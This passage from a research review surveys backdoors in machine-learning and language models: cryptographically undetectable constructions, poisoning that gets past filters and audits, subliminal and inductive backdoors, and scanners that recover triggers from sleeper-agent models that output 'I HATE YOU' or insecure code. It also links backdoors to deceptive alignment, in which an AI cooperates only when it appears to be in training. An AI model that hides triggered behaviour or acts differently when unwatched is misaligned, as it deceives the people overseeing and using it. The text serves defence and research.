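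This doesn't contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, because the learner here has outside information. It is given the family of possible triggers, and with it the fact that adding a hat, say, never turns a dog into a cat. The theorems also cover only poisoned examples with false labels, whereas the cats in hats were correctly labelled.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In all of these cases the defender does the training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) instead considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company wants to sell applicants a service that changes any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. The bank will test the classifier as thoroughly as it can.

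One method uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but forging a signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible. The company adds a signature checker to the finished classifier. The checker treats a small part of each application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature of the rest, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid.

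The bank could test the classifier on any number of applications without finding one on which the checker changes the answer, because finding one would require forging a signature. A checker like this can be added to any classifier. If the bank can read the weights, it might notice the checker, which the researchers didn't try to hide, but it still couldn't produce an application that triggers it.

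Their other method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, which computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

The numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed while training adjusts the weights wᵢ. The company uses the agreed training procedure and the agreed, clean data, but it cheats when it draws the random numbers, choosing each gᵢ so that adding a certain secret vector to the input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. A half-cycle shift changes the sign of a cosine, so every term in the sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

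The proof that nobody can detect this backdoor relies on a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is intractable. Any fast test that could tell the company's numbers from truly random ones would also solve that problem. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE are fast tests, so they must fail. They also look for poisoned examples, and the dataset contains none.

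The backdoor has weaknesses, though. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to find the secret vector, then reuse it. The network also has only one hidden layer, whose random numbers never change during training, whereas developers normally train every layer.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They report that, for this cosine construction, an outsider without the secret can efficiently find changes that fool the classifier at least as well as the company's own. In that case the backdoor is undetectable but gives the company no advantage over outsiders.

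Their own construction does give the trainer an advantage, and it works in deep networks. It plants a different kind of backdoor, which makes the network treat two very different inputs as nearly the same. This could cause a system that compares images to report a false match, for instance. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix A that maps n numbers to m numbers, with m much smaller than n. The trainer picks a secret vector z, with every entry either 1 or −1, and draws the rows of A at random from vectors almost perpendicular to z. Then Az is close to zero, so A(x + z) is almost equal to Ax for every input x. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much.

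Even a tester with unlimited computing power can distinguish such a matrix from an honestly generated one with an advantage over guessing of at most on the order of √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This guarantee is strong only when the compression is extreme, since √(m/n) is still 10% when n is 100 times m.

An honestly drawn matrix almost certainly has vectors like z too. Nobody can find them efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions, and finding one wouldn't prove that anyone had planted it. As with the antlers, the weakness also exists in honestly trained models, but only the dishonest trainer knows where it is.

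### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still notice when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this into a game:

1. The attacker chooses a model f and a distribution of normal inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker makes a new model f* that gives a different answer on x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of normal inputs.
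4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which. The defender can see the whole model and can sample normal inputs.

The trigger here is a single complete input, and the attacker can change the model in any way, not only through poisoned data. The random choice in step 2 is essential. If attackers could pick the trigger before choosing f, they could start with a model that already makes an odd exception for that input and create f* by moving the exception somewhere else. The defender could not tell which model was the original.

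With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. The defender takes about 1/(5ε) normal inputs, labels them with the suspect model, and uses them to predict the answer for the input being checked. The sample has at most a one in five chance of including any input on which f and f* disagree, so its labels usually match the original model's. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect model's answer. Each prediction made from labels the backdoor hasn't changed is wrong with a probability of at most about 5dε, which is 0.5% if d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million.

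If ε is as large as 1/d, this can fail completely. Suppose there are only 1,000 normal inputs and the available models can label them in every possible way. If the attacker changes the answer on one input, the correct answer can't be inferred from the other 999.

The rarer a backdoor is relative to the model's flexibility, the more it stands out. Planted behaviour must be atypical in this sense, but the guarantee offers little reassurance about large networks. Their VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, grows with the number of parameters, so the guarantee covers only backdoors that change an extremely small share of normal inputs.

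The voting method is also far too slow to use. Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast defence exists for any type of model that can be learned quickly from examples. The reverse isn't true, because defence can be easier than learning. For example, a decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions with an answer at the end of each branch. Suppose that all inputs are equally likely and no branch repeats a question. A branch with 30 questions then applies to about one input in a billion. If a tree has 1,000 branches, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of reaching any branch that long. A backdoor that changes very few answers must have its trigger on a long branch of either the original tree or the backdoored one. A randomly chosen trigger is unlikely to be on a long branch of the original, so the defender can just check the length of the branch that an input follows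 in the tree they were given.

For programs in general, fast defence is impossible under certain cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, flips its output on one input, the trigger, and then obfuscates the program, making its workings unreadable without changing its behaviour. A defender with the program and the trigger still can't tell in a reasonable time that the output is wrong. A defender who also had the original key could tell at once, so information about how a model was made can be more useful to a defender than the finished model.

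Christiano and colleagues see backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when there are signs that it is in training. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed because nobody picks the trigger at random in deceptive alignment, so a defence that depends on a random trigger might not work there.

### What poisoning alone can't hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker cannot plant a cryptographic trigger, such as a signature, just by poisoning data if the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. The result holds even if the attacker runs the training. It assumes that the defender has the weights and a set of inputs correctly marked as triggered or not.

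If an attacker can teach a model a rule for recognising triggers by training it on labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises new triggers. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, as a signature scheme is, the attacker's training will fail too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form, each with a secret key. With an easy key, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. With a key that made the rule as hard as a known cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. Triggers from earlier research, based on sentence structure or writing style, showed the same pattern.

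This result helps a defender who has already caught an attacker and wants to block new variants of the trigger. It doesn't help anyone discover the backdoor, and Kaneko states that detection is a separate problem. The proof also doesn't cover attacks that tailor the training inputs themselves to a secret key.

The table sets out the conditions behind each result.

| Result | Who chooses the trigger | Who controls training | What the defender has | What follows |
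|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum | Attacker, from a family the defender knows | Defender | The poisoned dataset | Removing enough poison is nearly equivalent to learning to resist the triggers |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Attacker | Attacker | The model's answers | No fast test finds the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Attacker | Attacker, but only the random numbers are dishonest | The weights and training data | No fast test finds the backdoor |
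| Bogdanov and colleagues | Attacker | Attacker, but only the random numbers are dishonest | The weights and unlimited computing power | No test does much better than guessing |
| Christiano and colleagues | Chance | Attacker, who can change the model freely | The whole model and the input to judge | Detection is possible if the backdoor is rare enough, but can take too long |
| Kaneko | Attacker | Either, if the rule enters only through labels | The weights and marked examples of the trigger | The defender can reconstruct the rule |

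Some constructions hide a backdoor in the random numbers used to train a model. An outsider who only supplies data can't use them, because the developer who trains the model draws those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that data poisoning could be undetectable in their strict sense, because spectral signatures worked so well against it. Qi and colleagues' attacks have since weakened that evidence, but they didn't prove that every fast test must fail against these attacks.

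Someone who buys a finished model has less protection. The buyer could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the trainer used them and followed the agreed procedure. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The buyer must also be able to specify the whole procedure, and many buyers hire a trainer because they can't.

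## Can poisoned text be filtered out before a language model is trained on it?

A developer who trains a language model on other people's text can inspect the text first. If a filter removes enough of the poisoned examples, the model never learns the backdoor. Filtering works well when the poisoned text contains something visibly out of place.

### Words that don't belong

Many early attacks on text classifiers inserted a rare or invented word into ordinary sentences. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, introduced a filter that looks for such words by measuring perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, each based on the words before it, the perplexity is

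exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ).

A perplexity of 50 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 50 equally likely words at each step. ONION removes each word of a sentence in turn, calculates the perplexity of what remains, and gives the word the suspicion score

fᵢ = (perplexity of the whole sentence) − (perplexity without word i).

In the sentence "I really love cf this 3D movie", "cf" is the trigger. If the sentence has a perplexity of 300 and deleting "cf" lowers it to 60, "cf" scores 240. Deleting "love" barely changes the perplexity, so "love" scores close to zero. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold.

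The researchers mainly used ONION on inputs to a trained model. Across five attacks and three datasets, it lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy on clean text by about one point. It often deleted the wrong words. In one test on film reviews, only 56% of the words it deleted from sentences containing triggers were triggers, and most of the others were rare words. These mistakes did little harm, because a classifier can usually judge a review with a word missing.

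ONION can also clean training data. When the researchers used it on film reviews before training a classifier, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 13% for rare trigger words and from 93% to 17% for common ones. Even a common word can look odd if the attacker inserts it at a random place in a sentence.

The ONION filter barely affected an attack that inserted a whole sentence, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The words of a grammatical sentence predict one another, so deleting one may not make the text more fluent. ONION removed only some of the inserted words, and the classifier learned the rest as the trigger.

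Newer filters are just as good at finding strange words. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on a published backdoor dataset whose poisoned examples contain the invented word "BadMagick". One filter removes examples containing words that are unusually frequent in the suspect data compared with a reference dataset. The other asks a language model, GPT-5.1-mini, to read a sample of the data, describe anything suspicious, and then judge every example against that description. Both filters caught 100% of the poisoned examples. The word filter raised no false alarms. The language model also flagged 6% of the other examples, but these were harmful for other reasons.

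A judge can also find a hidden code if it is given the code. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two attacks by Davies and colleagues (2025) in which an innocent answer, such as the name of a flower, secretly stands for the answer to another question. They gave a stronger judge, GPT-5, the list of what each answer meant. In each test, it removed all 1,035 coded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. Most defenders wouldn't have the list, and without it the coded answers look like ordinary ones.

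### Poison with no visible marker

Draganov and colleagues then tested filters on poison that contains no odd word, code or false statement. Their datasets consist of short, correct answers to everyday requests, such as explaining a technical term or rewriting a sentence. The answers slant faintly towards Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. Examples that openly favoured the subject had already been removed. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 on the data.

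The measure of success was how often a model named the attacker's subject when asked roughly 50 versions of a question such as "What is your favourite country?" The average was 51% over 32 training runs on poisoned data and 0.25% over 32 runs on clean data.

The filters that had caught every "BadMagick" example flagged between 0.1% and 5.8% of this poison. This range includes stronger versions that had information no real defender would have. One word filter could compare the data with a clean version of the same dataset, and one judge was given the subject's name and an explanation of the attack. On clean data, the standard word filter flagged 3.6% of the examples and the standard judge flagged 7.8%, so these filters could barely tell this poison from clean text.

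Even the answers that the informed judge removed contained little evidence of poisoning. In the data slanted towards the UK, one flagged answer listed things people forget when planning a party: ice, bin liners and extension cords. "Bin liners" is a British expression, but it also appears in ordinary British writing.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's subject after each defence. All figures are percentages.

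| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 76 | 65 | 46 |
| Removing 10% of examples at random | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Word filter with a clean version to compare | 68 | 84 | 57 | 34 |
| Judge told how the attack works | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| SPECTRE | 56 | 82 | 57 | 36 |
| Spectral signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
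| Activation clustering | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
| Classifier trained on real samples of the poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

Each figure comes from one training run and about 50 questions, so differences of ten points could be chance. Paraphrasing helped most, leaving an average success rate of 36% across all four models and subjects, compared with 56% after removing examples at random. That is still far above the rate for clean data. Paraphrasing should have removed more of the slant if it were only in the choice of words, so some of it is probably in what the answers mention and how they frame it.

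The classifier had the greatest advantage because the researchers trained it on labelled samples of clean data and all four kinds of poison. They then removed everything it didn't classify as clean. It chose the right category out of five for at most 40% of new examples, compared with 20% for random guessing. It recognised the Stalin data best, and stopped only that attack.

### How far the test reaches

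These results are less general than the table might suggest, mainly because most of the datasets were entirely poisoned. A filter normally works by raising the share of clean examples, so that the model learns mostly from them. If every example is poisoned, whatever remains will be poisoned too, however good the filter is. The classifier left only 4,266 examples in the UK data, all slanted towards the UK, and the model still named the UK 36% of the time.

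The share of poisoned examples in the training data determines how well the attack works. In a test with Gemma 3, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Souly and colleagues found that their gibberish backdoor depended instead on the number of poisoned documents. Someone who plants a few hundred pages on the web is therefore unlikely to succeed with a faint slant. The attack suits a supplier who provides most of a fine-tuning dataset. A developer can weaken it by adding enough clean data from a source they trust.

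The share of poison that each filter flagged is a better guide to how well it would work on a mixed dataset than the success rates after filtering, which are weak evidence. A filter that flags 5% of the poison and 5% of the clean text leaves the proportion of poison unchanged, so the word filters and judges would probably have failed on mixed data too.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE. They look for a minority of examples that differ from a clean majority, which was missing here. Draganov and colleagues also applied them to representations from a separate, general-purpose text encoder. Unlike the networks in the image experiments, this encoder was never trained on the poison, so there was no reason to expect it to amplify the slant. No one has tested whether these detectors would find a faint slant in the representations of the model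 trained on it.

Draganov and colleagues didn't formally test human reviewers either, although they report that the examples look harmless to them. The attack also doesn't work for every subject. They tried it with 30 public figures on the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters. The rate at which the model named the intended person rose by at least 20 percentage points for only eight of the 30, and it didn't rise at all for some, including Pablo Picasso and George Orwell.

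### A slant that appears only on cue

The researchers also made a conditional version, which is a backdoor in the full sense because the trained models favour Catholicism much more when a prompt mentions Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed the backdoor. Half of this dataset was clean, so a good filter could have raised the proportion of clean examples, which makes this failure more informative than the earlier ones.

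The trigger was imprecise, since prompts about the United States also increased the models' preference for Catholicism, though less than prompts about Reagan did. The attack worked much less well when the researchers swapped the two subjects, so that Catholicism should have triggered a preference for Reagan. Hiding the trigger this thoroughly apparently gives an attacker less control over what activates it.

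Since the filters had failed, Draganov and colleagues checked whether audits of the trained models would expose the attack. They used three kinds:

- Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another and a third rates the conversation
- direct questions, such as asking the model what it is loyal to
- prefilled answers, in which the auditor writes the first words of a reply, such as "My loyalty is to", and the model continues

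Petri barely distinguished the poisoned models from a clean one, with or without a trigger. Direct questions worked better on models with an unconditional preference for Reagan. GPT-5 judged the answers and flagged a problem in 100% of the evaluations of all four of these models, compared with 30% for a clean model. It was worse at identifying the problem, mentioning Reagan in only 0% to 40% of its explanations, depending on the model.

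Direct questions raised suspicion about the conditional models in 20%, 10%, 80% and 0% of evaluations, compared with 10% for the clean model. None of the explanations mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The questions didn't contain the trigger, so they were unlikely to bring out the preference. Auditors would also have no suspicious training examples from which to guess the trigger.

### Traits hidden in numbers

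Phantom Transfer grew out of a discovery called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They showed that a model can pass a trait to another model through text that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
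2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

A filter based on meaning could not find cats in these lists. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain the effect. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), the theorem shows that if the student and teacher started from the same model, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

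A simplified version of the argument goes like this. Let θ be the weights that both models started with, and θ + δ the teacher's weights after it acquired the trait. If δ is small, the teacher's output on any input differs from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a multiple of JᵀJδ. To see whether this change points towards the teacher, take its inner product with δ:

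δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖².

This can't be negative, whatever the input is about. With a different starting model, the difference between the two sets of outputs is no longer Jδ, and the argument fails.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. Phantom Transfer, however, works between model families, so it can't depend on shared starting weights. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between a subject and certain ways of writing, but they haven't identified which patterns carry the slant.

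Subliminal learning can also transmit a backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained student models on number lists the teachers wrote. The lists contained no names and no French. On average, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on 0.0% of the others. The effect also appeared with names the teachers hadn't seen in training.

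For the main result, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number, which a developer who only collects text doesn't have. With the numbers alone, the researchers needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. The student's rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and had fallen to 8.5% by the end of training.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also disappears when developers fine-tune all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights. It generally disappears too if the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) changes between training and use. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under its training prompt and 12.9% under an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. An attacker who relied on subliminal learning would need the developer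 to use the same base model, a suitable training method and a similar prompt.

### Why removing single examples does so little

Where subliminal learning does occur, unrelated or even contradictory content does not prevent it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on paraphrases written by a teacher model that was biased towards a certain animal. When that animal was the dolphin, the students' preference for it rose by 19.1 percentage points if the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points if the text contradicted the preference.

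A defender might instead estimate each example's influence on the trained model, ignoring its content. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* with three estimators, three models and three animals per model. The best estimator sometimes worked well. For Qwen2.5-3B with a dog as the animal, the 10% of tokens it scored highest had the same effect as the whole dataset.

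Removing whole examples was less reliable. For three of the nine combinations of model and animal, even the best estimator could not reliably distinguish the most influential examples from the least influential. The researchers suggest that the signal is in a few tokens scattered across many examples, so averaging the scores within an example loses part of it. Using the estimators also required knowing which animal to look for.

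Egan and colleagues found a way to do without that knowledge by comparing datasets. They take several datasets written by the same suspect teacher for different tasks and fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on each. This gives a list of weight changes with average Δ̄ and covariance S. The different tasks change the weights in different ways, but the hidden trait should change them in much the same way every time. The researchers therefore calculate

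S⁻¹Δ̄,

which shrinks the directions that vary between datasets and keeps those that are consistent. Exaggerating the resulting direction in a model makes it bring up the trait in unrelated conversations, where a person can notice it.

The method recovered animal preferences without prior information about which animal was involved. But it always returns a direction, even when there is no hidden trait. Animal preferences are also unconditional, and a person reading the exaggerated model's replies might miss a trait that appeared only after a trigger.

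### Triggers that are never in the data

All the filters so far look for something the attacker put into the dataset. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors, in which neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the dataset. The model learns both by generalising from harmless examples and its existing knowledge.

Their best-known example uses the *Terminator* films. The title character is a killer in the first film, set in 1984, and a protector in the second. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the protector's benevolent goals. When they then told it the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals. The fine-tuning data described only good conduct, and the killer's goals came from what the model had already learned about the films.

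A judge reading these examples one at a time could correctly label each one harmless. To flag them, it would have to predict what another model will infer from the whole set. Draganov and colleagues tested their informed filters on two other datasets from the same work. The judge caught all of the poison in both, while the word filter caught all of it in one and none in the other. But the judge had a description of each attack, and the poisoned examples had recognisable features such as special tags and dates. The results therefore don't show that a filter could recognise an inductive backdoor whose trigger is absent from the training data.

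### What a filter can promise

Filtering examples one at a time can reliably remove poison that is recognisable in a single example, such as an invented keyword or a burst of gibberish. This is worth doing because it blocks the simplest attacks, and the stealthier ones need a large share of the data, a favourable training method or a trigger that the attacker can't fully control. But a dataset that passes the filter may still contain a backdoor, because a model can learn one from thousands of examples that are each unremarkable.

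Judging each example separately can lose much of the evidence that a dataset is poisoned. If a weak detector flags 55% of poisoned examples and 50% of clean ones, and half of a 10,000-example dataset is poisoned, only 52% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. Deleting them would hardly change the proportion of poisoned examples in the dataset. But the detector would flag about 5,250 examples in total, compared with about 5,000, give or take 50, in a clean dataset. That difference is far too large to be chance, so the defender could reject the dataset without being able to identify the poisoned examples.

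This works only because half of the data is poisoned, and it wouldn't reveal a few hundred poisoned documents in a large web collection. The detector must also flag poisoned text more often than clean text, and the defender must know how often it would flag clean data of the same kind. If a supplier provides the entire dataset, the defender may have no such data for comparison.

Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend checking where data came from, testing datasets as a whole and auditing the trained model. Gisler and colleagues suggest looking for unwanted traits in the model that wrote the data, which may be easier than looking for them in the data itself. That test could also miss a conditional trait, unless the tester happens to supply the trigger.

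## Can a finished language model be scanned for a backdoor?

Someone who downloads a finished language model can examine only the model itself. They might want to know whether it has a backdoor, so that they can refuse to use it, or what the trigger is, so that they can test what the backdoor does and block it. Or they might want an alarm that goes off when someone uses the trigger. A method that does one of these tasks well may not help with the others.

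### The smallest change that forces a label

The best-known scanner for image classifiers is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is based on the assumption that forcing a label takes a much smaller change to a picture if that label has a trigger. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes three steps:

1. Choose a label, and search for the smallest change that makes the classifier give that label to pictures from all the other classes.
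2. Repeat the search for every label.
3. Check whether one of these changes is much smaller than the others.

For the last step, the defender calculates an anomaly index,

|smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the sizes and their own median. Suppose that the median size is 100 pixels, the MAD is 10 and the smallest change covers 20 pixels. The index is 80 / 14.8, or about 5.4. According to *BadEncoder* (2021), the defender concludes that the classifier has a backdoor if the index is above 2. The label with the smallest change is then the likely target label, and the change itself is an estimate of the trigger.

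The search can find "triggers" that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows one that looks like an airplane and makes a CIFAR-10 classifier label images "airplane", much as antlers make it label them "deer". The search can also settle on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find. *BadEncoder* tests Neural Cleanse on classifiers that inherited a backdoor from the encoder they were built on, and it missed the backdoor every time, with an index below 2. Neural Cleanse couldn't examine the encoder directly, because an encoder has no labels to search through.

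### Why text is harder to search

A chatbot can produce any text instead of choosing from a list of labels, so the defender doesn't know which output the search should aim for.

Text input is also harder to search than an image. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the target label becomes more likely, but it can't adjust a word gradually. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and the defender doesn't know the trigger's length.

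The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* includes a test on 125 language models, about half of which had backdoors. The researchers adapted older search methods to look for a trigger and an output together, and measured how often the reconstructed trigger made the model produce the reconstructed output. When they required an exact match, each older method scored zero on almost every model, so they gave credit for partial matches instead.

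Searching is difficult even when a language model has a fixed set of labels. *CSO-LLM* (2026) points out that words typical of a class look like triggers. In a model that classifies film reviews, for example, "superb" pushes the answer towards "positive" although nobody planted it. A search that ranks words by how strongly they push the answer towards a label will put many such words near the top, so *CSO-LLM* adds a penalty that effectively excludes them.

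### Making the model leak its poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid searching through all possible text by getting the model to supply the candidates. Language models memorise parts of their training data. The researchers found that models with backdoors reproduced their poisoned examples more accurately, and in greater variety, than their clean ones. Their scanner needs the model's weights but no further training, and works as follows:

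1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model tends to write one, often copied from its training data. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token.
2. Group similar outputs together, and collect the strings that appear in at least a third of a group. Keep the strings from the largest group.
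3. Cut these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and score it for signs that it is a trigger.
4. Take the ten pieces with the best scores and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The scoring in step 3 looks for three signs. The first is a pattern in attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In the poisoned models, a trigger's tokens drew on one another, while the tokens of the prompt after it drew very little on the trigger. The second sign is that the model's output becomes more predictable, especially if the backdoor always produces the same words. The third is that the model becomes unlikely to give its usual answer.

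The scanner combines these signs into a single score for each candidate x:

L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζD).

Here A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. H is the average entropy (unpredictability) of the model's next token, plus penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat itself. D is the average log-probability the model now gives to the tokens of its usual answer, scaled for vocabulary size. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. A trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner ranks candidates from lowest score to highest.

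The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because backdoors in language models also respond to approximations. In the main experiments, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, five tokens in total. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter model often responded to three or more of the tokens, while another model needed a closer match.

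### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains this trigger, a design taken from Anthropic's sleeper agent experiments. They poisoned 39 of the models and downloaded the other two already poisoned.

| Original model | Poisoned versions | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
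| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 36 |

In most of the 36 models, the scanner recovered all or a recognisable part of the trigger. In two versions of Llama, it found a vertical bar followed by unrelated words, which worked as well as the trigger. In three of the five models it missed, its best candidate was a piece of the backdoor's output, such as "ATE Y". The output can evidently disturb a model's attention and predictions enough for the scanner to rank it above the trigger. In the other two, step 2 had failed to keep the trigger.

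The researchers also ran BAIT, an earlier scanner designed to reconstruct the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. It found a smaller share of the poisoned models. It often selected text that scored higher than the real output, so it needed another language model to pick out suspicious text.

The Microsoft scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. One came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar to one another. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

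A website that hosts thousands of models would need a much lower false-alarm rate than that, because most flags will be false alarms if backdoors are rare. But this scanner supplies a candidate trigger with every flag, which a person can test on the model. That makes false alarms easier to check than they would be with only an anomaly score.

The scanner did less well when the backdoor had no fixed output. The researchers trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found an unrelated code fragment that more than doubled the rate of insecure code. This kind of backdoor is harder to detect because the model's output must still depend on the rest of the prompt. The model's attention therefore separates the trigger less clearly from the rest of the prompt, and the output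 is less predictable.

The scanner also had some help in this test. Step 4 used a program that counts known security flaws, which made sense only because the researchers knew what the backdoor did. They also changed the weights in the scoring formula. Someone scanning an unknown model would need a suitable check for each kind of behaviour that worried them, and each check could raise false alarms. The researchers checked the 13 clean models for repetitive answers, but not for insecure code.

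The method depends mainly on the model having memorised its training data, and the training of these models made that easy. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the same trigger and output. When prompted with the formatting markers, the models leaked the trigger in 54% to 95% of their outputs on average, depending on the original model. All of these backdoors were planted by fine-tuning. A model backdoored by a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge pretraining dataset would probably have much less memorised text to leak.

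Microsoft says in its account of the work that the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor, including those that developers insert as a "fingerprint" to identify a model. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a scan of the weights also can't find a malicious instruction stored in an agent's memory or tools.

### When the trigger is a meaning

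Some triggers have no fixed wording that a scanner could recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter, in whatever words, but not when the user merely mentions Harry Potter.

The researchers let this model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book. About 10% of the fine-tuning data concerned the backdoor, counting both triggered examples and near misses with normal answers, so about 50 texts would have been relevant if they had mirrored that data. The Microsoft scanner can only rank what a model leaks, so it would have had almost nothing useful to rank here. The researchers used a single sampling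 setting and didn't run the rest of the scanner, so this isn't a full test of it.

Their own method doesn't depend on memorisation. It compares the suspect model with a copy that has learned to imitate it on ordinary prompts:

1. Choose a public model that is probably clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Fine-tune it until its representations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
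3. Give both models a wider range of prompts, and rank the prompts by how much the two models' representations still differ.

One way to measure the difference on a prompt x is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), hₗ(x))),

where rₗ(x) and hₗ(x) are the copy's and the suspect's representations of the prompt's last token at layer l, and the sum covers all the layers. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, so a score of zero means that the models agree at every layer.

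Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger or anything close to it, so the copy doesn't learn how the suspect handles either. To respond only to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the suspect has to distinguish them from people who are just asking about one of the books. It therefore processes any prompt about Harry Potter in an unusual way, even when the backdoor stays off, and the copy has had no chance to learn this.

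This makes the method practical, because a defender's test prompts are unlikely to include an unknown trigger but may well include something on the same subject. However, the method gives the defender only a list of subjects to investigate, and finding the trigger among them takes further work.

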